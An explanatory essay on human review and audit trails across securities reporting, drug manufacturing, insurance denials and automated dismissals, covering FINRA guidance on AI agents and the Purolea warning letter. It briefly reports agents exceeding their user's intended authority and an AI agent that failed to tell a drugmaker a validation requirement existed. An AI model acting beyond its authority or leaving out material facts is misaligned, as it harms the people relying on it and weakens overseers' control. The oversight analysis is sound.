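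Brokers and exchanges report to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) whenever they receive, route, change, cancel or execute an order. Each report carries an identifier, which the system uses to link the reports into a full history of the order. An investigator can, for example, follow a customer's order through three brokers to the exchange where it traded. The exchanges and FINRA did not report that the system was complete until July 2024.

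By then the database cost far more to run than planned. In 2016 the SEC had expected running costs of about $55.8 million a year, and the plan it approved assumed 14.6 trillion records a year. According to the SEC concept release, the first budget for 2025 was over $248 million, and the volume had reached more than ten times the forecast. Divided by the 2024 volume, that budget comes to about $1.60 per million events, not counting what brokers spend on reporting. Any approval step would cost far more per event, but the total was large enough for the industry to dispute.

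The large trading firm Citadel Securities and a trade group won a court ruling in July 2025 that invalidated the audit trail's funding plan (Bloomberg Law, *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win*, 2025). The SEC began to cut the audit trail's costs that September and approved further changes in March 2026 (RegAlert, *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs*, 2026). These let the operators delete data older than three years, take longer to process reports and stop collecting some of them, and cap their spending. The 2026 budget fell to about $156 million.

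Regulators have cut back the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) to reduce costs, but have kept its core. They also removed customers' names, addresses and birth years, mainly over privacy and security. Investigators can therefore no longer identify an individual customer from the CAT alone and have to use other sources, including the electronic successor to the blue questionnaires.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail and pay for it with money from Congress. Brokers and exchanges would report substantially the same information as before, according to Randall's *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (2026). Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that most time-stamping clocks would have to stay within 50 milliseconds of federal time, and that firms would keep the synchronisation logs for at least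 three years. Comments are due by 25 January 2027. SEC chairman Atkins wrote in *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT* (2026) that the transition would probably not be complete until late 2027.

Even the companies paying for the system have mostly argued about who should fund it and how much data it should hold. Citadel, Nasdaq and SIFMA, the brokers' trade body, supported public funding. That would remove the industry's main financial complaint, but the system would depend on the SEC's budget, which Congress can cut.

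### Guidance on AI agents at brokers

FINRA's December 2025 report was written when brokers used generative AI mostly to summarise documents and extract information from them, but it includes a page on agents. The first risk listed there is "AI agents acting autonomously without human validation and approval". Others are that an agent may exceed the authority its user intended, and that a long chain of steps can be hard to trace afterwards.

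FINRA suggests that firms consider where to put a human in the loop, how to track an agent's actions and decisions, and how to restrict what it can do. For generative AI in general, it also suggests storing prompts and outputs, recording which model version the firm used and when, and having people check outputs regularly for errors and bias. FINRA's report states that it creates no new legal requirements.

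FINRA Rule 3110 still requires a broker to have a supervisory system reasonably designed for its business. FINRA considers its rules technologically neutral, so they apply even when an AI agent does the work. The rule does not require the broker to approve each of the agent's actions. The broker could rely on restrictions and later checks, as it already does for trading programs, but it would have to persuade an examiner that these were reasonable, which would be difficult without a log.

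Regulators and politicians paid more attention to AI agents in 2026. In its next annual report, FINRA scrutinized agents and called for tighter controls on AI (Almazora, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, 2026). Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reminded firms that they and their senior managers remain responsible for meeting their obligations when they use agents (Professional Adviser, *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026). Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC for its position on agents that trade for retail brokers' customers (Law360, *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*).

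Shaw (2026) wrote in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* that few financial firms had adopted clear policies on human oversight, even as they used AI more than ever.

### Where the comparison with agents fails

To check an order to buy shares against limits, software needs only a few details, such as the stock, the price and the quantity. It can compare the price with the public market price and the quantity with a preset maximum, and both comparisons have a definite answer. A company can set similar limits on some of an AI agent's work, such as how much it spends or how many emails it sends in an hour.

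A limit against sending a customer a misleading answer is much harder to write. Software that enforced it would have to interpret the answer, which usually means using a second AI model that can also be wrong. Makers of coding agents already let software of this kind decide some requests that a person used to approve, but unlike a price limit, it has to interpret what it checks.

Even in trading, a broker's Market Access controls do not check whether an agent understood its instructions. A customer might tell an agent to make a retirement account safer, and the agent might sell the bonds and buy shares in a single company. If each order is small, close to the market price and within the customer's means, the controls would pass them all, because they protect the broker and the market from runaway orders.

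Trading also has a natural place for a check, since every order has to go through a broker to reach an exchange, while an office agent may act through email, a payment system and a customer database, each with its own permissions. Knight could also sell the shares it had bought by mistake, at a known price, but a company whose agent emails patients' records to a stranger cannot undo the disclosure.

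Office work is easier to supervise than trading in one respect, though, because it is less urgent. A market maker loses money if it waits three seconds for approval, but a company can usually wait an hour to order steel without losing anything. In most offices, the main pressure on approvals is the cost of reviewers' time. Trading firms had to stop approving each order, and they had good substitutes for approval. Many companies that use agents are freer to keep approvals and have worse substitutes, so the disappearance of approvals from trading is a poor reason for them to drop theirs.

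## Audit trails and electronic signatures in drug manufacturing

Drug manufacturers have kept the approval step that stockbrokers gave up. A batch of tablets can wait a few days for a signature without losing value, and selling an unreviewed batch is illegal. Government inspectors also visit the factories and read the records themselves, whereas software vendors choose and pay their own auditors.

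### Who releases a batch

US rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP) require a drug manufacturer to have a quality unit, which must review each batch's production records before the company releases the batch. The unit can reject a batch that production staff want to ship. If the company breaks these rules, its drugs are legally "adulterated", even if nothing is wrong with them. In the EU, a named professional, the Qualified Person, must certify each batch.

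Patients and pharmacists can't see whether a tablet contains the right dose. Many laboratory tests destroy the tablets they measure, so a manufacturer can test only a sample. For the rest, it relies on records showing that staff weighed the right ingredients and kept to the right temperatures. Somebody has to judge whether those records are good enough.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks whether a drugmaker's quality unit has real authority. *FDA warns drugmakers in India, China, and the US for GMP issues* (2026), from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the FDA told one manufacturer to give its quality unit enough authority and resources. The FDA warned another, Safrel Pharmaceuticals in New Jersey, for having no quality unit. The EU AI Act will require similar authority and support for people who oversee high-risk AI systems, but drug inspectors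 already enforce this requirement for quality units.

### What the trail and the signature must contain

The FDA issued 21 CFR Part 11 in 1997 to set the conditions under which electronic records and signatures can replace paper ones. Other rules, such as those on good manufacturing practice (GMP), determine which records a company must keep and who must sign them.

*Part 11—Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (eCFR, 1997) requires a secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trail that independently records when an operator creates, changes or deletes a record. A change may not obscure the earlier entry, so if a technician corrects a weight from 5.2 to 5.0 kilograms, an investigator must be able to see both figures. The audit trail clause does not require a reason for the correction. The company must keep the trail at least as long as the record itself and let the FDA review and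 copy it.

Under Part 11, a signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. Microsoft's Payables Agent records a name and a date when a reviewer clicks "Done", but a Part 11 signature must also state what the signer meant by it. Each signature belongs to one person, and nobody else may use it. A signature that doesn't rely on biometrics needs at least two components, such as a user name and a password. Companies must also have written policies that hold people accountable for what they sign.

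These provisions make it hard for signers to deny their signatures, but they do not slow signing down. A person who signs many records in one sitting needs both signature components for the first record and only one for the rest.

### The retreat of 2003

Companies complained about the cost of Part 11. Many older laboratory systems had no audit trail, so complying could mean replacing working equipment and then validating the new software (proving that it works reliably). In February 2003 the FDA withdrew its earlier guidance and began to re-examine the rule, as BioPharm International (2003) reported. The FDA issued the final version of its new guidance, *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2003), in September.

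The FDA would now interpret the scope of Part 11 narrowly. According to *21 CFR Part 11* (2026), a guide by the software company IntuitionLabs, the agency also temporarily stopped enforcing the rule's requirements on validation, audit trails, record retention and copying, and largely excused systems from before the rule took effect. Pharmaceutical Technology reported that many in the industry had welcomed the draft and expected a much lighter compliance burden.

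The FDA relaxed enforcement of the audit trail requirements before the signature requirements, which were not on that list. Logging is cheap in software designed for it but expensive to add to old equipment. Quality staff, however, had always signed batch records and now only had to do so on a screen. The GMP rules still applied, so the FDA could act against a company that destroyed test results even where it did not enforce Part 11. Part 11's audit trail clause still has its 1997 wording.

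### Deleted results and unofficial tests

In the 2010s, FDA inspectors reported many manufacturers for unreliable records. In 2014 the agency warned the Indian company USV for back-dating records and failing to restrict access to its quality control systems. After the FDA inspected another USV facility, the company found 25 deleted test results in the audit trails of two instruments used for sterility testing, according to RAPS. The deletions had continued until someone read the trails.

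Other companies kept unfavorable results out of the official record. RAPS (2014) reported that inspectors found staff at a Sun Pharma plant in Gujarat running "trial" tests on drug samples. Laboratories can use such trials to test a sample until it passes and then record only an official test. A substandard batch with a 20% chance of passing any one test has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The signature on the official result can be genuine, and the reviewer who approves it may never learn about the failures.

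Shared logins were another recurrent problem. If five analysts use one account, the audit trail shows when somebody deleted a result but not who did it. Wockhardt, another Indian manufacturer, was accused of trying to hide data while inspectors were on site, according to RAPS. Unger Consulting's *GMP Drug Warning Letters Issued in Calendar Year 2015* (2016) reproduces that year's data integrity findings in about fifty pages.

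Because the FDA had become better at detecting falsification, these findings do not prove that it was becoming more common, or that the concession of 2003 had encouraged it. Pink Sheet's *FDA's Improved Forensics Uncovers More Manufacturing Data Integrity Issues* attributes part of that improvement to one investigation, in which the agency learned to find hidden information on a company's computers.

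### What Ranbaxy lost

That investigation concerned Ranbaxy, then India's largest drug company. According to Pink Sheet's *Ranbaxy’s “Persistent” Data Integrity Problems, Systemic GMP Violations Drove Consent Decree*, the FDA found violations at five of its sites in India and the United States, starting in 2006. FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma* lists what followed:

- In September 2008, the FDA issued warning letters and an import alert for drugs from two Indian plants. The ban covered more than 30 drugs, according to Tucker (2013), in *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty*.
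- In February 2009, it applied its Application Integrity Policy to one of the plants. Under this policy, the FDA can stop reviewing applications to sell new drugs when it does not trust the data.
- In January 2012, the Justice Department filed a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces, which restricted the company's operations.
- In May 2013, Ranbaxy's US subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felony charges.

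Ranbaxy admitted distributing adulterated drugs, failing to file required reports and making false statements to the FDA, according to Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013). Some of the false statements were about the dates of stability tests on its antibiotics. The company paid $500 million, including $350 million to settle civil claims.

Fear of the regulator matters more here than it did at Knight Capital, because false records, unlike runaway trades, can be profitable until someone discovers them. But the FDA imposed the import ban about two years after its first findings, and patients were taking the drugs in the meantime.

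### Review by exception

Even an honest reviewer can struggle with the length of the record. Suppose a batch has 2,000 electronic entries, such as weights, temperatures and times. At 15 seconds each, reading them would take more than eight hours. Many manufacturers therefore use review by exception, in which software compares every entry with its permitted range and the reviewer examines only the deviations it flags. If it flags 15 and each takes ten minutes, the review takes two and a half hours.

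This may well be the better review, because few people stay alert through 1,985 normal entries and the reviewer can now find out why a tank was too warm. But the signature now means that the reviewer has dealt with the flagged entries and trusts the software to have flagged everything important, whereas it used to mean that a person had read the record and found it acceptable. Part 11 requires signers to state the meaning of a signature, but both kinds of reviewer can truthfully write "review". Doctors' signatures on insurance denials raise a similar question about how much of the file they cover.

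Much of the responsibility therefore moves to the people who set the ranges and validate the software, much as it moves to the people who set the trading limits at a broker. Fixed ranges also miss some problems, such as a temperature that rises slowly over thirty batches without leaving its range, or a false entry that falls within the range.

AI makes this harder when it judges how serious a deviation is. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, describes one client's tool in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. The tool rated each deviation's risk, and the quality team approved every rating. A later review of several months' ratings found that one packaging site had never received a "high", though some of its deviations should have. The tool had learned from a sterile manufacturing site and looked for words such as "sterile", which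 the packaging site's reports did not contain. This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, but the later review caught an error that the quality team had missed when approving each rating. The error would have been even harder to find if the system had sent only "high" ratings to a person.

### An AI agent's paperwork

The FDA has applied its rules on human review to AI agents. In October 2025, its investigators inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a Michigan company that made homeopathic drugs. They found insects and filth, missing tests for microbes, and a quality unit that had not ensured batch records were reviewed before release. The owner said the company had used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and production records.

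In its warning letter *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the FDA called the failure to review these documents a violation of the GMP rules. If the company resumes production, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear any AI agent output or recommendation that the company uses for GMP work. The FDA based this demand on the quality unit's existing duties, so it did not need a new law on AI.

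Such a signature might achieve little. Purolea had sold drugs without first validating its production process. When investigators raised this, the owner replied that she had not known of the requirement because the AI agent had never told her. She would still have missed the omission even if she had read and signed every document. The FDA advised the company to hire a qualified consultant, which addresses this weakness better than another signature would.

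The letter to Purolea does not mean the FDA opposes AI, a lawyer told Eglovitch (2026) in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*. Purolea had so many other faults that its case is weak evidence of how the agency would treat a well-run factory. An FDA official quoted by RAPS described AI as software whose use must comply with GMP, and stressed that "ultimately, decisions are made by people". *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the FDA's drug centre added guidance on assuring the quality of AI-based manufacturing software to its list of plans for the year, but the list is not binding.

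Many quality departments may already fall short of these expectations. Pharmaceutical Online's *Your Quality Team Is Already Using AI To Draft Compliance Documents* reports that staff draft deviation reports with general-purpose AI that their companies have not validated. A reviewer who receives such a draft may not know that AI wrote it.

### Europe's draft Annex 22

European regulators have considered a stricter approach that would keep some models out of important decisions even if a person approves the result. From July to October 2025, the European Commission and PIC/S, an international association of drug inspectorates, consulted on adding an AI annex to their good manufacturing practice (GMP) guidelines.

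PIC/S's *Annex 22* covers "critical" applications, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that stop learning before use and always give the same output for the same input. A model that sorts damaged vials from good ones could qualify. It says generative AI and large language models should not be used in critical applications, which excludes most of today's AI agents. In other applications, qualified staff must be responsible for ensuring that the output is suitable.

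For the permitted models, the draft lets a company test a model less if an operator makes the final decision. The company must then describe the operator's responsibility, keep records of the process, and monitor the operator's training and consistency as it would for any other manual task. Depending on the risk, the operator may have to check every output. The draft also suggests that a model could label a case "undecided" when its confidence is very low, which would suit review by exception.

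Another clause requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. If human inspectors catch 96 of every 100 damaged vials, the model must catch at least 96, so the company first has to measure how well its inspectors perform. Drug makers know how to do this because EU rules on sterile medicines require a yearly test of staff who inspect vials by eye, using samples with known defects and allowing for fatigue. The test is very similar to planting forged invoices in a clerk's queue. Extending such tests to people who review documents would take more work, because a misleading deviation report is harder to prepare than a cracked vial.

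The exclusion of generative AI may not last. The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, and the European Medicines Agency's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026) describes support for allowing such models. At a workshop that began on 30 June 2026, the agency asked experts how much human oversight is still necessary when software restricts a model, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of safeguards is enough. In *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (O'Connell, 2026), Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the agency's inspectors' group, said the drafters were considering judging a model by its effect on patients and products instead of by its type.

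The inspectors planned to send the Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026. On 25 November, Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad* still described the annex as a work in progress.

### Inspection and the power to stop sales

FDA inspections made audit trails more effective than Part 11 could have on its own. An investigator who can copy an audit trail and search the laboratory's computers can find a deleted test years later, and the deletion itself becomes evidence. Companies therefore have a reason to review their own audit trails before the FDA does. Inspections are less effective at finding tests that staff never entered in the system.

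The FDA's power to stop sales protects signatures from competitive pressure. A manufacturer that skipped the quality unit's review could release its drugs sooner and more cheaply, but the FDA can keep those drugs out of the US market wherever the company makes them. Manufacturers therefore gain from skipping the review only while they escape detection, as Purolea did for a time. Inspectors can also determine whether the signer had the authority to refuse. They have no comparable way to tell whether a reviewer read the record attentively, so signatures have survived more reliably than careful review.

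This system also requires honest manufacturers to spend time on reviews, use validated software and hold stock until it is released. Import bans can also remove drugs that patients need. If Europe keeps its exclusion of language models, it will avoid their errors in critical decisions but lose any chance of them catching a contaminated batch that a tired reviewer would have released.

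## Doctors' sign-off on health insurance denials

A drugmaker can lose its market by releasing a bad batch, but when a health insurer wrongly refuses to pay for treatment, the insurer or the employer whose plan it runs saves money, and the patient or clinic bears the cost. Many US states therefore require a doctor to review refusals on medical grounds, but that doctor usually works for the insurer. At Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, doctors were reportedly signing refusals in batches well before companies used language models.

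### A decision reserved for doctors

US insurers pay only for treatment they consider medically necessary. A program can reject a bill because a code is missing, but a refusal on medical grounds requires clinical judgement. California's Health and Safety Code allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues, to issue such denials. Under the same code, a clerk or a program can give approvals.

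Insurers also promise a doctor's review themselves. Under Cigna's plan documents, a medical director, a doctor employed to review claims, decides what is medically necessary. A patient who disagrees can appeal to the insurer and then, often, to an outside reviewer.

### How PxDx worked

In March 2023 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation of a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". They relied on internal records and interviews with former employees, who described the process as follows:

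1. Cigna listed certain tests and procedures, with the diagnoses for which it would pay for each.
2. After treating a patient, a clinic sent Cigna a bill with codes for the procedure and the diagnosis.
3. Software compared the codes with the list. If they matched, Cigna paid automatically.
4. If they did not match, the software sent the claim to a medical director for denial.
5. The medical director signed denials in batches, without opening the patients' files.
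6. The patient received a letter, signed by that doctor, saying that the treatment was not medically necessary.

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the same work would have taken 25,000 hours, or nearly 80 doctors working full time for those two months. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, adding that 50 denials took ten seconds.

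The conclusion does not depend on the exact average. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Even if she had spent 40 eight-hour days on nothing else, she would have had less than ten seconds for each claim.

Alan Muney, the former pediatrician whose team built PxDx, explained that an ordinary denial went through a nurse and a doctor and could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna found it cheaper to pay small claims than to review them. Until PxDx removed that cost, the duty to involve a doctor had protected patients for a reason that had little to do with medical judgement: it made small denials unprofitable.

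Cigna added a test of the autonomic nervous system to the list after estimating in 2014 that doing so would lead it to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million in medical costs, or roughly $135 per denial. An ordinary review would probably have cost more than that.

Cigna still kept records, and each month it sent its medical directors a scorecard with the number of PxDx cases they had handled. The company used these figures to track output, and journalists later used them to show how little time the doctors had spent on the cases.

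### Cigna's defence

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". In a press release that July, Cigna (2023) defended PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. In a longer statement on its website, Cigna adds that the system covers about 50 tests and procedures, uses no AI, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. Cigna also says that the review takes place after treatment, so it cannot stop a patient from getting care, and that its medical directors review claims whose codes do not match.

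The 94% figure is compatible with the investigation. If it held in early 2022, the 300,000 denials were the remaining 6% of about five million claims. But the duty to involve a doctor applies only to those denials, and Cigna did not give a different figure in its statement for the time its doctors spent on them.

A better argument for PxDx is that if Cigna's published policy covers a chemical peel only for certain diagnoses, a doctor who reads the patient's whole file may find nothing that would change the decision. A clinic that used the wrong code can correct it and get paid.

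However, the codes do not always settle whether a test was necessary. Nick van Terheyden, a physician insured through Cigna, had a $350 blood test because his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and the test confirmed it. Cigna denied the claim, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the record and found the test necessary. The software can therefore miss information in a patient's file, though one case cannot establish how often this happened.

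PxDx illustrates one of two forms of decoupling, depending on what the rule required. If the rule required a doctor to decide each denial, Cigna's staff broke it, which is policy–practice decoupling. If it required only a doctor's signature, they followed it without serving its purpose, which is means–ends decoupling. Cigna's lawyers have argued for a reading close to the second.

### "Pushes the button"

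Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected Cigna's argument that it complied with its own plan because doctors were the ones using the system. He held that the plan's wording does not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". On this reading, the conduct the patients describe is policy–practice decoupling.

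The ruling does not establish that Cigna's doctors behaved this way. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, including the 1.2 seconds, and asks whether the alleged conduct would be a violation. Drozd concluded that it would violate both the plan and California's rule on who may deny care. He added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm.

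The judge made one factual finding, which was that three of the six plaintiffs had never had claims denied through PxDx. Those three therefore could not challenge the process. The finding relied on Cigna's own records. Cigna sends a specific letter with every PxDx denial, and one of its medical officers testified that no such letters existed for these plaintiffs. The plaintiffs alleged that Cigna often concealed its use of the system but offered no evidence of this.

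In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether some services were medically necessary, but denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". By August 2026, two plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. In their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties proposed March 2027 for finishing their written arguments on whether the case can proceed as a class action. The court had scheduled the trial for November 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

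### nH Predict and care after hospital

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth, another large insurer, concerns nH Predict, a tool from its subsidiary naviHealth that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. The patients in the case had Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide federal health coverage for older people. They allege that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors to end their coverage. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions.

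The complaint also alleges an error rate of 90%, based on how often patients won when they appealed. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this figure could greatly overstate the share of all denials that were wrong.

No court has decided whether nH Predict replaced doctors' judgement. Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal law pre-empts them, but let the patients sue for breach of contract. UnitedHealth had stated in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In both lawsuits, patients can use the insurer's promise to challenge the process. That basis is fragile because an insurer could change the wording of future plans wherever no law requires a doctor to decide.

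*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March by the US District Court for the District of Minnesota, required UnitedHealth to disclose documents on whether it had designed the tool to replace physicians, how much it expected to save, and how its internal AI review board oversaw the tool. UnitedHealth did not have to hand over the source code. The court also cited an October 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing suggests a link, but other policy changes could have contributed, and a higher denial rate does not show whether doctors read the files.

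The order also addresses pressure on staff by requiring UnitedHealth to disclose performance evaluations and pay policies for the coordinators and medical directors who recommend whether care should continue. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers expected employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length that the software predicted. If so, measuring reviewers' time would not show whether their review was a formality, because a reviewer could spend half an hour on a file and still have almost no freedom to disagree.

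The case is moving slowly. In May 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota reset the deadlines for evidence and class certification (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). UnitedHealth then asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which can bar damages that would effectively change a price filed with a regulator. In August, the patients replied that the deadline for new defences had passed more than a year earlier (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition*, 2026).

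### What SB 1120 asks of the reviewer

California's legislature responded with *California SB 1120* (2024), which took effect in January 2025 and bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may determine medical necessity, and they must do so "by reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's individual circumstances and, where applicable, clinical history.

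California already allowed only licensed professionals to issue denials, so the main change for reviewers is this description of what they must consider. The description makes Cigna's argument about PxDx much harder to repeat, because a doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds has not considered each patient's circumstances. Denying that its system is an algorithm would not help an insurer, because SB 1120 also covers any "other software tool". The law also applies to reviews after treatment, which is when PxDx operates.

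SB 1120 sets a maximum time for a review but no minimum. The maximum is generally five business days for a decision before treatment and 72 hours in urgent cases. So an insurer with too few doctors can meet the deadlines by shortening each review, as the purchasing managers in Besanson's queueing example could. The statute also does not require reviewers to be independent of the insurer, though software may not "supplant" their decisions.

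Several other states passed related laws in 2025:

- Texas, in SB 815, barred insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part, and let the state insurance commissioner audit such systems.
- Arizona, in HB 2175, required a medical director to review each medical denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.
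- Maryland, in HB 820, adopted rules similar to California's.
- Nebraska, in LB 77, barred insurers from using AI as the sole basis for a denial on medical grounds.

Arizona's wording comes closest to requiring independence, but it concerns how the doctor reaches a decision and still lets the insurer employ the doctor. None of these laws sets a minimum review time. Nebraska's ban on AI as the "sole" basis is easier to satisfy with a signature than California's list of what the reviewer must consider.

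Federal claims rules for employer health plans prohibit insurers from basing reviewers' pay or promotion on how likely they are to support denials, and require that someone other than the original reviewer decide an appeal. Cigna says that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. Its scorecards counted cases handled and did not expressly reward denials. But former Cigna doctors said that the PxDx figures were all denials, so a doctor who wanted a higher count had to deny more claims.

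### How California checks compliance

California health plans must file their written review procedures with the state, and regulators check compliance in periodic on-site surveys. Regulators can also inspect the software and impose a penalty for each failure. A denial letter to the treating provider must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible, so the provider can at least ask what that person considered.

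These powers would let an inspector select 100 denials and ask when the reviewer opened each file, what the reviewer read and how often the reviewer overruled the software. Auditors ask similar questions about management review controls. But SB 1120 does not expressly require insurers to log this information.

The guidance published so far does not specify what would prove that a doctor reviewed a claim. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) repeats the statute's requirements and mainly explains how they relate to federal discrimination law. The department's *2026 Instructions for Utilization Review Policies & Procedures* cover the documents that insurers file, but a filed procedure is weak evidence of daily practice. Cigna's plan documents also provided for a decision by a medical director.

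Many patients are outside these state laws. States cannot apply their insurance laws to health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most workers with employer insurance. Medicare Advantage is also mostly regulated by the federal government. Phillips (2024) noted in *Newly Enacted Statutes Impacting Health Plans*, a letter to California health plans, that the year's new statutes generally did not apply to Medicare Advantage.

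### Medicare and federal pre-emption

Medicare also requires a physician or other suitable health professional with relevant expertise to review the decision before a Medicare Advantage insurer refuses care on medical grounds. Since 2024, insurers have also had to base these decisions on the individual patient's circumstances. The agency that runs Medicare explained that an algorithm may assist, but that a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending coverage. The agency proposed further rules on AI in November 2024 but left them out of the final version in April 2025.

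In January 2026 the agency began a trial called WISeR in six states. Technology companies use AI to screen requests for certain treatments in traditional Medicare, but only a licensed clinician can refuse a request. The companies receive a share of the savings, so the clinician's employer earns more when refusals save money. The same incentive makes clinicians' sign-off hard to trust in private insurance.

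Federal politicians have also tried to limit state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and called for federal legislation to override some of them. Trump's executive order cannot itself repeal SB 1120. If a court or Congress invalidated the law for regulating AI, California's older rule that only a licensed professional may deny care would probably survive, because it does not mention AI. Drozd relied on that older rule in the Cigna case.

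### Has the review changed?

Published figures do not show whether doctors now review denials more carefully. Insurers generally do not publish how long their doctors spend on each denial, so there is no newer figure to compare with the 1.2 seconds from 2022.

Appeal outcomes are easier to find. In May 2023, ProPublica reported a congressional committee chair's figures showing that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment in advance, and won about 80% of those appeals. Cigna thus reversed about 16% of all these refusals, and nobody knows how many of the rest were wrong. Across Medicare Advantage, the health policy organisation KFF found that insurers reversed 83% of appealed denials in 2022 and 82% in 2023. These figures predate SB 1120, which does not cover Medicare Advantage.

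Appeals are much rarer in other plans. PBS News Hour cited federal data showing that patients appealed about 0.2% of more than 49 million denials in 2021. Even if every appeal had succeeded, insurers would have reversed only about one denial in 500. Cigna expected 5% of patients to appeal PxDx denials. An insurer can therefore keep most of the savings from carelessly denying small claims.

A change in the rate of successful appeals would also be hard to interpret. The rate could fall because doctors had become more careful or because patients with strong cases had stopped appealing. It could rise because clinics had started sending missing records with their appeals, in which case the original denials may have been reasonable given the records available.

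Federal rules now require Medicare Advantage insurers and some others to publish how many requests for advance approval they deny, how many they approve after an appeal, and how long decisions take. The reported time runs from the request to the decision, so it includes time spent waiting in a queue and doesn't show how long a doctor spent on the review.

The time doctors spend on each review would be more informative, particularly when it is very short. A doctor cannot read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so a time that short rules out a real review. A longer time proves much less, because a doctor can leave a file open while doing something else, or read it carefully under pressure to agree with the software. If a state set a two-minute minimum, an insurer could comply by disabling the "deny" button for the first two minutes. Regulators would learn more by having independent doctors review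 a random sample of denials, including those nobody appealed.

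## Human review in hiring and in dismissing drivers

A job applicant whom software has ranked 900th out of 1,000 may never learn that software did the ranking. Lawmakers have written rules on automated decisions partly to protect such people, but many of these rules stop applying once a person makes the decision, so an employer can avoid them by putting a person in charge. How much that person has to do depends on the wording of each rule. European courts have examined what the person contributed to the decision, while New York City mostly lets employers judge this themselves.

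### Decisions based "solely" on automation

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Losing a job normally counts as such an effect. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

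Lawyers have long worried about the word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR, according to *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, an article from Cloisters, a London barristers' chambers. If any human involvement were enough to escape Article 22, a company could pay someone to click "confirm". Europe's data protection regulators rejected that reading in guidelines they revised in 2018. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the intervention must be more than symbolic, and the person intervening must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

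This resembles the EU AI Act's requirements for overseers. Under the AI Act, a deployer with an incompetent overseer breaches one duty, but under Article 22 of the GDPR, the law treats the decision as if no person had taken part.

### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

Four Uber drivers tested this rule in the Dutch courts after Uber, which has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, permanently deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber said that software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and then two members of its risk team made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to examine facts besides the software's output.

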